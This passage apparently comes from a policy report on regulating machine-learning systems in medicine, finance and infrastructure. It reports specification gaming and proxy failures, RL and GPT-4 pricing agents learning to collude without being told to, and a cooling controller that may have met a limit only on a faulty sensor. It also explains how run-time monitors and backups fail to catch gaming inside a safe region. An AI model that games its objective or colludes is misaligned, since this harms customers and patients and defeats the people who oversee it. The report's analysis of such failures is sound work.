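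Doctors gave vasopressin 39% of the time. A system that could change norepinephrine by at most 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute at each step recommended vasopressin 12% of the time. A version with steps of up to 0.2 and no penalty for unfamiliar actions recommended it 97% of the time, and two other versions recommended it every time. Restricting the options for one drug can therefore change what a system recommends for another, so a regulator can't assume that a shorter list of options only makes the system more cautious.

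Zou and colleagues report a gain of more than 15% in what they call "survival improvement probability", which is how often the system's predicted reward beats the doctors' average, minus 50%. It doesn't measure the change in the share of patients who live. The version that recommended vasopressin 97% of the time had the highest result, at 25%.

Only a prospective trial, in which doctors treat new patients with the system's help, can settle whether advice like this saves lives. OVISS has not had one, and Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before anyone uses it at the bedside. Trials of RL in other areas of medicine have been less risky or very small. The REINFORCE trial, which Kalimouttou and colleagues cite, used RL to personalise messages encouraging patients to take their medicine. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu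 and colleagues, 2023) tested insulin advice on 16 patients. Their average blood glucose fell, but the trial had no comparison group. Such a trial can show that doctors can use the advice safely for a short time, but not that RL avoids the failures seen in simulated glucose control.

### Two supervised models that failed patients

The best-documented failure of a proxy in medicine involves a supervised model that outputs a single number. US health systems used it to pick patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. The developer had trained it to predict each patient's future healthcare costs, as a proxy for how much care the patient needed.

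*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the algorithm's scores with patients' actual health. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. The model predicted costs well for both groups, but less money had been spent on Black patients with the same illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. Because the scores were based on predicted costs, patients who couldn't get treatment appeared healthier than they were.

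The researchers then simulated a selection without this gap. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off for automatic selection with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The Black share of those flagged for extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation shows how many patients the proxy had misplaced, but retraining the algorithm would not necessarily produce the same result. When the researchers and the developer tried a target that combined health with cost, the bias fell by 84% on their measure.

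The repair did not change the learning method or the output. A health system could have used the original model for years while complying fully with a narrow-task rule, and an inspector who checked the model's accuracy at predicting costs would have found no reason to object.

The Epic sepsis model failed in a different way. Epic, whose medical-record software many US hospitals use, offered them a supervised model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. At the alert threshold studied, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays.

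That is plain inaccuracy, and gaming isn't needed to explain it. A later study suggested that some of the model's remaining accuracy may have come from the doctors. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture or starts antibiotics, and these orders go into the record. A model that uses the record can then raise its sepsis risk score and be counted as correct, even though its prediction gives the doctor no new information.

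Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) checked for this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. The model's AUC was 0.62 when they counted all predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, but it fell to about the level of guessing when they also excluded predictions made after doctors had shown signs of suspecting sepsis. The model therefore gave almost no useful early warning, though this doesn't prove which entries in the record it used.

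Relying on doctors' orders is a shortcut, like recognising a hospital from a metal token on an X-ray. This shortcut could create a feedback loop if a hospital retrained the model on records in which the model's alerts had prompted the blood cultures. The model would learn that patients it flagged tend to get cultures, and that patients who get cultures tend to have a recorded diagnosis of sepsis.

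### The FDA's experiment with lists

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has tried something close to an output restriction. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from the rules for medical devices if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, and must work with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and test results. It must also offer recommendations to a health professional, and let that professional review the reasons for them so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

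In 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted the condition about recommendations narrowly. Software that gave a doctor a list of treatment options could be exempt from the device rules, even if it ranked them by priority, but software that gave one specific course of treatment could not (Fulmer and Paulsen, *Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software*, 2022). The FDA seems to have relied heavily on the plural "recommendations" in the statute, as the law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

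*What FDA Guidance Means For The Future Of Health Software* (Danzis and Dworkin, 2026) describes critics' complaint that developers had to build artificial choices into their software even when clinical guidelines pointed to one best treatment. For example, if only one antibiotic will work, listing a second can only do harm.

Others objected to the wider reach of the guidance, which also brought many risk scores under the device rules. In a letter published by the Senate HELP Committee (2024), Senator Bill Cassidy argued that the FDA had exceeded the exemption Congress wrote and asked what evidence the agency had of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too readily. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, complained that many makers of medical-record software had deliberately limited its features to avoid regulation, according to the trade publication Healthcare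 Dive. Gottlieb has an interest in the matter because he sits on the board of an AI health company. His claim is still plausible, since some developers will remove a feature instead of making it safer if a rule makes its output expensive to provide.

In January 2026, the FDA partly relaxed its position. In the new version of *Clinical Decision Support Software*, the FDA (2026) still holds that software giving a specific treatment directive fails the condition about recommendations. But the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA can later withdraw this enforcement discretion. Danzis and Dworkin add that the agency hasn't explained how a developer should decide when a single recommendation is clinically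 appropriate.

The FDA's examples show where it now draws the line:

| Software | Treatment under the 2026 guidance |
|---|---|
| Lists treatment options for asthma | Exempt if a doctor can review the basis |
| Recommends one approved antibiotic from symptoms and history | Enforcement discretion |
| Predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking and test results | Enforcement discretion |
| Predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours | Device |
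| Raises an alarm for sepsis | Device |
| Ranks possible diagnoses from a medical image | Device |

In deciding which software needs device oversight, the FDA gives more weight to urgency than to the number of options, because a doctor in a hurry has no time to check the software's reasoning and is more likely to trust it. A sepsis alarm like Epic's therefore needs oversight, and so would a bedside version of OVISS, since it gives urgent treatment advice. This is true whether or not the developer used RL. The FDA recommends that developers summarise their method so that doctors can judge the advice, but it doesn't prefer one learning method to another.

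### Does a list limit gaming?

Showing the doctor a list limits gaming much less than it might seem to, because the software still searches just as many options. In the earlier model with normally distributed values and errors, the top score among 1,000 options overstates that option's true value by 2.29 on average. If the doctor picked at random from the top five, the average overstatement would still be about 2.0.

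Giving a doctor a list of five options doesn't make exploits easier to avoid. If one option in 10,000 is an exploit with a top score, a search of 100,000 options will find about ten exploits, which would fill the list and leave the doctor without a good option.

A list of options helps when the doctor has information that the software lacks. A doctor who remembers that a patient reacted badly to the first drug can choose the second, provided that it is a real alternative. This depends on the doctor's knowledge and the time to use it, so the condition that doctors can review the software's reasoning probably protects patients more than the list does. That condition is closer to an authority restriction, although the FDA applies it to the software's design and doesn't check whether busy doctors review the reasoning.

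A longer-lasting problem is that software changes after approval. Congress has allowed device makers to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future updates and how the maker will test them. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release those updates without a new application. A Senate committee report quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, says the plans allow certain improvements "with minimal disruption".

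These plans could prevent feedback loops or make them routine. A plan might let a maker retrain a prognosis model every year and release the new version if its AUC improves. But van Amsterdam and colleagues showed that the AUC can also improve because patients die as predicted. The regulator would then have approved in advance an update whose higher AUC came from harm to patients. A safer plan would require test data from patients whose treatment the model had not influenced.

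### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A pilot scheme in Utah combines a very short list of permitted treatments with much weaker human control. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes an app from the company Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. The app uses photographs of the face and patients' answers in a fixed format. According to the company, it can choose only from treatments approved in advance. It prescribes only creams and other treatments applied to the skin, and it doesn't handle severe acne.

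Human review loosens in three stages during the year-long pilot:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
2. For the next stage, covering 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily afterwards.
3. After that, physicians review a sample once a week.

The pilot therefore keeps its output restriction throughout but drops its authority restriction after the first stage. This may well be reasonable for acne creams, because somebody has already judged every treatment on the list acceptable, and a poor choice will usually mean irritated skin or a few wasted weeks. The same three stages would be much harder to defend for vasopressin, even though OVISS has a shorter list.

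The list doesn't prevent every kind of gaming. A patient who wants a particular cream can learn which answers produce it, and a patient with severe acne can describe it as mild to avoid being turned away. The company could also measure the system by how many prescriptions it issues, which would favour prescribing over sending people to a dermatologist. Nothing in the published description suggests that Nolla does this, but the output restriction wouldn't prevent it.

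Nolla's main evidence is that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations. Agreement is a proxy for good treatment. Automation bias could have raised the figure if the clinicians saw the recommendation before forming their own view. Agreement is also more likely when there are few options and the cases are mild.

Weekly sampling will catch common errors but can miss rare ones for a long time. If 1% of prescriptions were wrong and physicians checked 20 a week, 82% of weekly samples would contain no errors. After ten weeks, there would still be a 13% chance that the physicians had seen none.

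Utah had already faced criticism for this approach. In January 2026, it let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. In April, the state's medical licensing board urged officials in a letter to suspend the pilot, the law firm Hooper Lundy reports in *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's reply the next day, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The campaign group Public Citizen (2026) objected that such staged schemes make human review occasional instead of continuous.

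The legal position is also unsettled. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether the Nolla system is a medical device that needed the FDA's permission. The 2026 guidance suggests that it is a device. The FDA counts software as one if it analyses images taken for a medical purpose or makes treatment recommendations to patients. The Nolla app appears to do both, and limiting it to a short list of approved creams does not change that.

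## What has happened in finance?

Programs that set prices provide the strongest case for restricting how developers train commercial systems. In simulated markets, reinforcement learning programs have learned to keep prices high together, although nobody told them to and they could not communicate.

### Sellers that learned not to undercut each other

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, built a market with two sellers of similar products. In each round, the sellers simultaneously chose from 15 prices, knowing both prices from the previous round. Each unit cost 1 to make. If each seller maximized its own profit in a single round, both would charge about 1.47, the competitive price. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.92.

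Each seller used Q-learning, a simple form of RL that keeps its estimates in a table. The table had a row for each of the 225 possible pairs of previous prices and a column for each of the 15 prices the seller could charge next. Each cell estimated the total profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. After every round, the program updated the one cell it had just used:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × [profit this round + δ × highest value in the next row]

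In the main experiment, the learning rate α was 0.15 and the discount factor δ was 0.95. The program charged the price with the highest value in its row, except when it picked a price at random to explore. Random picks made up 67% of choices after 100,000 rounds and less than 2% after a million.

Calvano and colleagues measured the sellers' profits on a scale from 0% (competitive profit) to 100% (monopoly profit). The sellers reached 85% in the main experiment, and between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning rates and amounts of exploration. Under the model's demand formula, monopoly profit is 51% above competitive profit, so at 85% the sellers earned about 44% more than they would have by competing.

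To find out why neither seller undercut the other, the researchers forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. If both were charging 1.78 and one dropped to 1.58, it would earn about 10% more in that round, according to the demand formula. In the next round both sellers charged about 1.55 on average, which would leave the first seller earning about 21% less than before the cut. Prices usually recovered within five to seven rounds. Over the long run, the cut cost the seller about 3% of its profit. Economists call this a reward-punishment scheme, and many regard it as the mark of real collusion.

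The sellers colluded much less when they gave little weight to the future. With δ at 0.35, their profit gain fell to 16%, and rounding prices to the nearest allowed value could account for 12 points of that. Sellers that couldn't remember past prices also came close to competing. The number of allowed prices made little difference, since the profit gain was still 70% with 100 prices instead of 15. Restricting sellers to a short list of outputs therefore did not prevent collusion, but shortening their planning horizon nearly eliminated it, much as MONA prevented multi-step cheating by rewarding one step at a time.

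This may not count as specification gaming, because the pricing program's owner asked for profit and got it. Collusion harms customers and weakens the competition that lawmakers rely on to keep prices low. A hospital would want to fix a system that sent patients home too early, but the owner of a colluding program has no such reason to change it.

### Would it happen in a real market?

Calvano and colleagues' programs learned slowly. With mid-range settings, they needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take eight years if prices changed every five minutes. A firm could train its program in a simulator first, but what the program learns there may not carry over to a new rival. When the researchers paired trained programs with new rivals, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then rose again in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

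The market was also simple. The gain fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. It also fell below 60% when a seller entered and left at random. All the sellers used the same kind of algorithm, and Calvano and colleagues accept that coordination may be harder when sellers use different kinds.

Other economists doubt that the programs were colluding at all. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), Abada and Lambin attribute the high prices to programs that explore too poorly to find that undercutting would be profitable. Calvano and colleagues later called this "spurious" collusion, to distinguish it from "genuine" collusion, which punishment sustains. Customers pay too much in both cases, but the difference affects how long high prices last. A firm whose program misses a profitable price cut can gain by buying a better one, while a firm in genuine collusion gains nothing by leaving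 it. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) casts some doubt on whether better programs would lower prices, arguing that broad families of reasonable algorithms can reach high prices without any threat of punishment.

Language models weaken the objection about slow learning. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer reported in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) that pricing agents built on GPT-4, now an old model, reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went. Nobody had trained GPT-4 with RL to set prices in that market, so a rule against using RL for pricing would not have covered it.

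A ban on learning in the live market would also miss some collusion. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (2025) reports an experiment on whether people would delegate pricing to a Q-learning program that had trained against copies of itself and then stopped learning. The program's final strategy was to cooperate with a cooperative rival and punish a price cut for one round. A programmer could write that rule by hand, and a supervised model could learn to copy it.

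### Two routes to collusion in trading

Traders usually can't see what their rivals did, which ought to make collusion harder. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated a market in which two Q-learning programs knew the true value of an asset and chose how much to trade. The programs made more profit if both held back, because heavy trading by both moved the price towards the true value. Noise traders placed random orders, and another group of investors responded to the price but ignored news about the asset's value. A market maker set the price after seeing only the total of the programs' and noise traders' orders.

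At every noise level Dou and colleagues tested, the programs earned more on average than competing traders would have. Profits were highest when noise was very low or very high, because collusion arose in two different ways.

| | Price trigger | Over-pruning |
|---|---|---|
| When it occurs | Little noise, and many investors who ignore news | Much noise, or few investors who ignore news |
| Why the programs hold back | A large price movement sets off a period of heavy trading that hurts both | Unlucky losses make heavy trading look worse than it is |
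| Effect of more noise | Less collusion | More collusion |
| Effect of valuing the future more | More collusion | Little change |

The price trigger works like the punishment in the pricing experiment, but each program reacts to the market price instead of a rival's visible choice. Dou and colleagues call this route "artificial intelligence" and the other route "artificial stupidity".

As an example of over-pruning, suppose heavy trading earns 10 on average and light trading earns 8, and the program's estimates match these averages. With a learning rate of 0.01, one loss of 300 lowers its estimate for heavy trading to 6.9 (0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 300), leaving aside future profits. The program then switches to light trading and rarely gets the data that would correct the estimate. A lucky profit of 320 would raise the estimate to 13.1, but the program would keep trading heavily and the estimate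 would drift back to 10. Only the underestimate lasts, and both programs profit when they both make it.

The hospital ranker that received no data from unopened scans had the same fault. A short planning horizon would not correct it, and neither would a ban on reinforcement learning if a trading firm could still retrain a supervised model on the results of its own trades.

The simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one trade per millisecond, 20 million periods would fit into a single US trading day, but 50 billion would take more than eight years of trading, and real markets would change in that time. Collusion also weakened as the number of informed traders rose. Where it occurred, it made prices less informative and trading harder for everyone else.

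Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires agreement or intent. This is a fair objection to the word, and it matters in law because antitrust enforcers look for communication or shared intent. It does not refute the economic finding, since other investors lose the same amount whatever the behaviour is called.

### When lenders stopped asking questions

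The mortgage models used before the 2008 financial crisis were much closer to what a narrow-task rule would allow. They estimated a borrower's chance of default from facts such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value. In *The failure of models that predict failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) studied how such models performed on US subprime mortgages issued between 1997 and 2006.

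During those years, lenders sold a growing share of their loans to investors, a practice called securitisation. A lender that keeps a loan has good reason to find out whether the borrower's job is secure, but one that sells it is paid according to the facts reported to investors, so it gains little by asking about anything else. Rajan and colleagues found that lenders increasingly set interest rates using only the reported facts. A model fitted to loans from the period of low securitisation then underpredicted defaults, especially among borrowers for whom the unreported information mattered most.

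Suppose half of the applicants with a certain credit score have secure jobs and a 5% chance of default, and the other half have insecure jobs and a 25% chance. A careful loan officer turns away the second group, so the recorded default rate is 5%. When the officer stops asking about jobs, both groups get loans and the rate rises to 15%, but a model trained on the earlier loans still predicts 5%.

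Limiting every prediction to a probability between 0 and 1 prevented absurd answers but didn't keep the predictions correct. Because lenders were all responding to the same incentive, many predictions became wrong in the same direction. This could happen without anyone altering an application, the way borrowers do in strategic classification. Even accurate facts could mean something different because they no longer came with a loan officer's unrecorded judgement.

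Securitisation can't fully explain why models that predict loan defaults fail, since they have also failed when private securitisation barely existed. A rule allowing only supervised learning would not have helped, with or without securitisation. Retraining would have helped only after enough of the new borrowers had defaulted, and by then investors would already own the loans.

### Reinforcement learning inside hard limits

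Nasdaq, the US stock exchange, uses RL for a much smaller decision. Its Midpoint Extended Life Order (M-ELO) is meant for patient investors who worry that a faster trader will buy from or sell to them just before the price moves. The order waits briefly, then trades halfway between the best available buying and selling prices. Nasdaq set the wait at half a second in 2018 and cut it to 10 milliseconds in 2020.

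In September 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved a version called Dynamic M-ELO, in which an RL model adjusts the wait. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2023) sets out what the model may do:

- **Actions.** Every 30 seconds, for each stock, it can leave the wait unchanged, or raise or lower it by 0.25 or 0.50 milliseconds.
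- **Range.** The wait starts each day at 1.25 milliseconds and normally has to stay between 0.25 and 2.50.
- **Objective.** The model aims for a higher fill rate (the share of orders that trade) and lower mark-outs, which measure how far the price moves against investors after they trade.
- **Override.** If a stock's price becomes unusually unstable, a fixed rule raises the wait to 12 milliseconds for at least three-quarters of a second. The wait also defaults to 12 if the model's signal fails.

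Nasdaq retrains the model every week, outside trading hours, and discards the new version if it performs worse. It doesn't need SEC approval to change how much weight the model gives to its 142 inputs, but it does need approval to change the inputs themselves, the range or the size of the steps. It keeps every old version for inspection and warns traders if it expects retraining to change either measure by 10% or more.

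The model makes nearly 780 decisions a day for each stock, so the number of possible sequences is enormous. But no sequence can do much harm, because the limit applies to the wait itself as well as to each change to it. The action limit that failed in the glucose simulation applied only to each dose.

Fixed limits protect people only if every permitted value is acceptable. The sellers in Calvano and colleagues' study also had a fixed range of prices, but it included the monopoly price. Nasdaq's range contains only short waits, and using M-ELO is voluntary. M-ELO trades made up only about 0.12% of the value traded in US-listed shares in July 2023.

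One critic, R. T. Leuchtkafer, argued that the model would give Nasdaq improper discretion over customers' orders, because after retraining it could treat the same order differently in identical market conditions. The SEC replied that the procedure is fixed before each trading day. It conceded that the model's full details are "not readily intelligible" and that nobody could easily predict how long a particular wait would be. But it considered the published limits sufficient.

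In Nasdaq's simulations, fill rates rose by 20.3% and mark-outs fell by 11.4%. Nasdaq added these together and reported a combined improvement of 31.7%, which means little because the two figures measure different things. *Nasdaq Finalizes Rollout of AI Order Type* (Basar, 2024) reports that Nasdaq finished introducing the system in the second quarter of 2024. Its chief executive, Adena Friedman, said that trading volume and fill rates had each risen by 20%. A shorter wait can easily improve fill rates at the expense of mark-outs, but Friedman gave no figure for mark-outs, which would show whether investors got worse prices in exchange for quicker trades.

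Dynamic M-ELO satisfies a strict output restriction. It acts without a person's approval, but within limits that Nasdaq cannot change on its own. A supervised-only rule would forbid it, and its published record contains no evidence that forbidding it would make investors safer.

### What the rules restrict

US bank regulators have moved away from detailed requirements for models. In April 2026, three agencies replaced the model-risk guidance that banks had followed since 2011. They also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). In *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the Federal Reserve says it expects the new version to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*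 states that the new guidance sets no enforceable standards.

The guidance covers how a bank manages its models, and does not limit the models' outputs, training or authority. According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, it explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI. It therefore covers a classifier that predicts loan defaults but not an AI agent that moves money. A narrow-task rule would prioritize the agent over the classifier. Banks remain responsible for running such agents safely, but this guidance contains no instructions for doing so.

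European rules are stricter about what trading programs may do. Under the MiFID II directive and its technical standards, investment firms must test their trading algorithms and set automatic limits on the price, size and number of orders. Staff must monitor trading as it happens and be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. These rules restrict outputs and authority and impose duties of conduct, but they allow any training method. They protect markets well against a program that suddenly floods them with orders. They would not stop the collusion that Dou and colleagues describe, in which programs profit by trading too little and so never reach the limits. The EU AI Act separately treats credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use.

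US states have concentrated on software that several competitors share. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, restricts conduct by forbidding anyone to use or distribute a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or to coerce others into adopting its recommended prices. A law New York passed in 2025 bars landlords from setting rents on the recommendation of software that coordinates between them, so it is also partly an authority restriction. Neither law forbids reinforcement learning, and neither clearly covers two firms whose separate programs learn to keep prices high without any agreement.

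Calvano and colleagues suggest that courts could obtain a suspect pricing program and test it in a copy of its market, which nobody can do with a human manager. The results could be hard to interpret. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) describes earlier work showing that a program can appear to punish a price cut even when its strategy is not a punishment scheme. A reliable test would have to check every way one seller could depart from its strategy. Researchers have done this for a market with two possible prices, but with 15 prices there are far too many strategies to check one by one.

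## What happens when RL runs infrastructure, and why has aviation begun without it?

Several companies already let reinforcement learning control physical equipment, and cooling is the best-documented case. Large buildings and data centres remove heat with chillers, pumps, fans and cooling towers. Engineers normally run this equipment by fixed rules drawn from experience and physics. No set of rules can suit every combination of weather, demand and ageing machinery, so a program that learns from the plant's records could do better.

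Low energy use is the natural reward, but a system rewarded for nothing else would switch the cooling off. Engineers therefore have to set limits on what the system may do that cover everything else people want from the plant, such as comfortable rooms and undamaged machines.

### Cooling a building under 83 limits

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe live tests by DeepMind, Google and Trane, a company that provides building management systems. One test took place at a university's chiller plant, the other in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Their system, BCOOLER, chose 12 settings every five minutes, in four steps:

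1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings, all of which obeyed 59 fixed limits.
2. Ten neural networks predicted how much energy each combination would use over the next 15 minutes. They also predicted 24 sensor readings that had to stay within bounds.
3. It discarded every combination likely to push a reading out of bounds, with a wider safety margin where the ten networks disagreed.
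4. It usually picked the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for disagreement. About 5% of the time it tried a promising but uncertain combination instead, to learn from the result.

The penalty in the last step is a defence against regressional failure, because the networks tend to disagree most where they have little data.

BCOOLER and the existing rules ran each plant on alternate days for three months. In hours with similar weather and demand, the university plant used 9% less energy under BCOOLER than under the rules, and the plant at the other site used 13% less. In the test for which Luo and colleagues give details, BCOOLER kept sensor readings within bounds about as reliably as the rules did.

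They report no outright exploit, but some of their difficulties resemble failures that simpler models have had. Early versions of the networks ignored the settings. The old rules had chosen many of the same settings throughout the historical data, so a network could predict energy use accurately from the weather and demand alone, yet be useless for choosing settings. The team detected this by changing one setting at a time and comparing the prediction with what cooling engineers expected. Correcting the problem sometimes made the ordinary error score worse. For some relationships, the networks improved only after the team discarded the data collected under the old rules, which was about ten times as plentiful as BCOOLER's own.

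A second difficulty was that sensors had drifted. The water in a shared supply pipe had to stay at or below 45°F. The sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the one in the pipe, so a chiller set to 45°F produced water that the pipe sensor measured at 43°F, colder than necessary. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the pipe reading to 45°F.

Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it is one if the pipe sensor was accurate. If the pipe sensor was the faulty one, the water was at 47°F, and the system saved energy by breaking the limit while appearing to obey it. The reward would be the same in both cases, so training could not distinguish them.

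Setting the limits took a lot of work. Building managers could easily recognise an unacceptable situation, but they had never needed to list every one in advance. Some limits conflicted so badly that no permitted setting remained. Others forbade sensible actions taken under the old rules, so the team relaxed those limits. The engineers could guarantee that BCOOLER would stay within the limits on settings, but not the limits on sensor readings, which depended on predictions. That is unfortunate, because in the simulated glucose experiment a limit on situations worked much better than a limit on actions.

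### How much have data centres saved?

BCOOLER grew out of Google's work on its own data centres. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes an AI that only made recommendations, which staff carried out. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that staff found this took too much effort, so Google let the system control the cooling directly. The system cut the energy used per unit of cooling by 12% at launch and by about 30% nine months later.

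Google thus gave up a restriction on the system's authority because it was tedious, and relied on tighter limits instead. It kept the system within a narrower operating range than the system could have used, which reduced the savings. The system discarded low-confidence actions, and a local controller checked every instruction against its own limits before carrying it out. Staff could take back control at any time. Gamble and Gao expected to widen the operating range as the technology matured.

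Others have kept the learning away from the live plant. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) explains that learning online risked unsafe temperatures. Meta's engineers instead tried different airflow settings in a physics simulator, starting from recorded conditions, and trained the controller on the settings that earned the best reward. Meta's *Closed Loop Cooling Explained* (2026) says the system is no longer an experiment. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Zhan, Zhu and colleagues trained a controller by offline RL and ran it in a working data centre for 2,000 hours without breaking a safety or operating limit.

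| System | Where it ran | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|
| Google, direct control | Several data centres | About 30% less energy per unit of cooling |
| BCOOLER | Two sites, three months each | 9% and 13% of the cooling plant's energy |
| Meta | One pilot region, from 2021 | 20% of supply-fan energy and 4% of water |
| Zhan and colleagues | One working data centre | 14–21% of cooling energy |

These percentages don't measure the same thing. Google compared its system with past performance, while the BCOOLER team alternated days with a rule-based controller that engineers had just retuned. Meta's energy figure covers only the fans that supply air, so it leaves out any extra energy the servers' own fans used because the servers were warmer. Uptime Intelligence's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such figures may say little about what another operator would save. According to *Digital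 Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), critics faulted Google's original 40% for lacking peer review and reproducibility. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a survey, concludes that evidence from real deployments has not kept up with the algorithms. The size of the savings is therefore uncertain. The safety record is better than the simulations of traffic and glucose control suggest, probably because engineers limited what these systems could do and kept a working alternative.

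It is hard to say whether a supervised-only rule would forbid these systems. Each of BCOOLER's networks learned by regression to predict recorded outcomes, and only the search and the daily retraining on its own results made the whole system RL. Meta's controller learned from examples that its engineers had selected for high reward, which is close to supervised learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the BCOOLER tests as RL, but it does not count Google's data centres unless a public primary source shows that they use RL and not predictive control. Yet Luo and colleagues describe the core algorithm as similar in both.

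Power grids leave less room for mistakes. When a transmission line nears its limit, operators can redirect the flow by changing how lines connect at substations, but there are too many combinations to check by hand. RTE, the French grid operator, has run competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which programs make these choices on a simulated grid. A program rewarded only for relieving overloaded lines could do so by cutting off a town, so the simulator ends the run when customers lose their supply. This research has stayed mostly in simulation because, on a real grid, one overloaded line can disconnect and overload its neighbours in turn, and an operator can't let a program learn by causing blackouts.

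### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers who can't fully check a learned controller can surround it with parts they can check, an approach called run-time assurance. A monitor watches the system and hands control to a simple backup if the learned controller is about to take the system outside a region known to be safe. Engineers then have to verify the monitor, the switch and the backup, but not the learned controller. Researchers can sometimes prove properties of a learned controller directly, as they have for the small ACAS Xu networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, but this gets much harder as networks grow.

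The cooling systems had a basic version. If BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount, or could find no permitted setting, the plant went back to its old rules. A stricter design switches before anything goes wrong, which means working out how much warning the backup needs:

switching point = limit − fastest rise × (time between checks + time the backup needs)

Suppose the water must stay below 45°F and can warm by at most 0.2°F a minute. The monitor checks it every five minutes, and the backup needs ten minutes to stop the warming. The monitor has to switch control to the backup at 42°F, because the water could warm by another 3°F in those 15 minutes. A slower backup would require switching at a lower temperature, which would leave the learned controller a smaller temperature range in which to save energy.

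Temperature alone may not be enough to decide when to switch. BCOOLER could turn chillers on and off no more than once every two hours. If the learned controller shuts down a chiller just before demand rises, the water may still be cold when the plant loses the capacity to meet that demand. A monitor would have to account for which chillers are available two hours ahead. Luo and colleagues avoided the problem by using fixed rules to set how many chillers run.

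Even a perfect switch protects only against dangers that somebody has defined. It would not stop a system from gaming its objective inside the safe region. A monitor that checked the distance between cars would have let the simulated self-driving cars block the motorway's on-ramps. A monitor would also miss a false reading if it relied on the same faulty sensor as the controller. If the pipe sensor in the BCOOLER test did read 2°F too low, the monitor would have received a reading of 45°F and left the system in charge. A separate sensor would help with that, but there is no similar fix for a hazard that the building managers forgot to list.

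The backup also has to be safe when it takes over. A building warms slowly, so returning to the old rules is usually harmless. An aircraft close to the ground can't pause in a neutral state, and its backup may have only seconds to recover.

### The aviation standard that leaves RL out

Aviation has the closest thing to an existing training restriction. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, began work in 2019 on a draft standard that SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. The first issue covers models trained by supervised learning that do not adapt once in service, and only up to assurance level C, according to the committee's presentation to a US Federal Aviation Administration meeting, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). It applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to air traffic systems on the ground.

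Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, mention that the industry wants machine learning to interpret scenes in poor visibility and predict the best flight path. Before building such a system, a developer asks what would happen if it failed. The worst credible effect determines how much evidence the developer must produce.

| Assurance level | Worst effect of a failure | Acceptable failure rate for large aeroplanes |
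|---|---|---|
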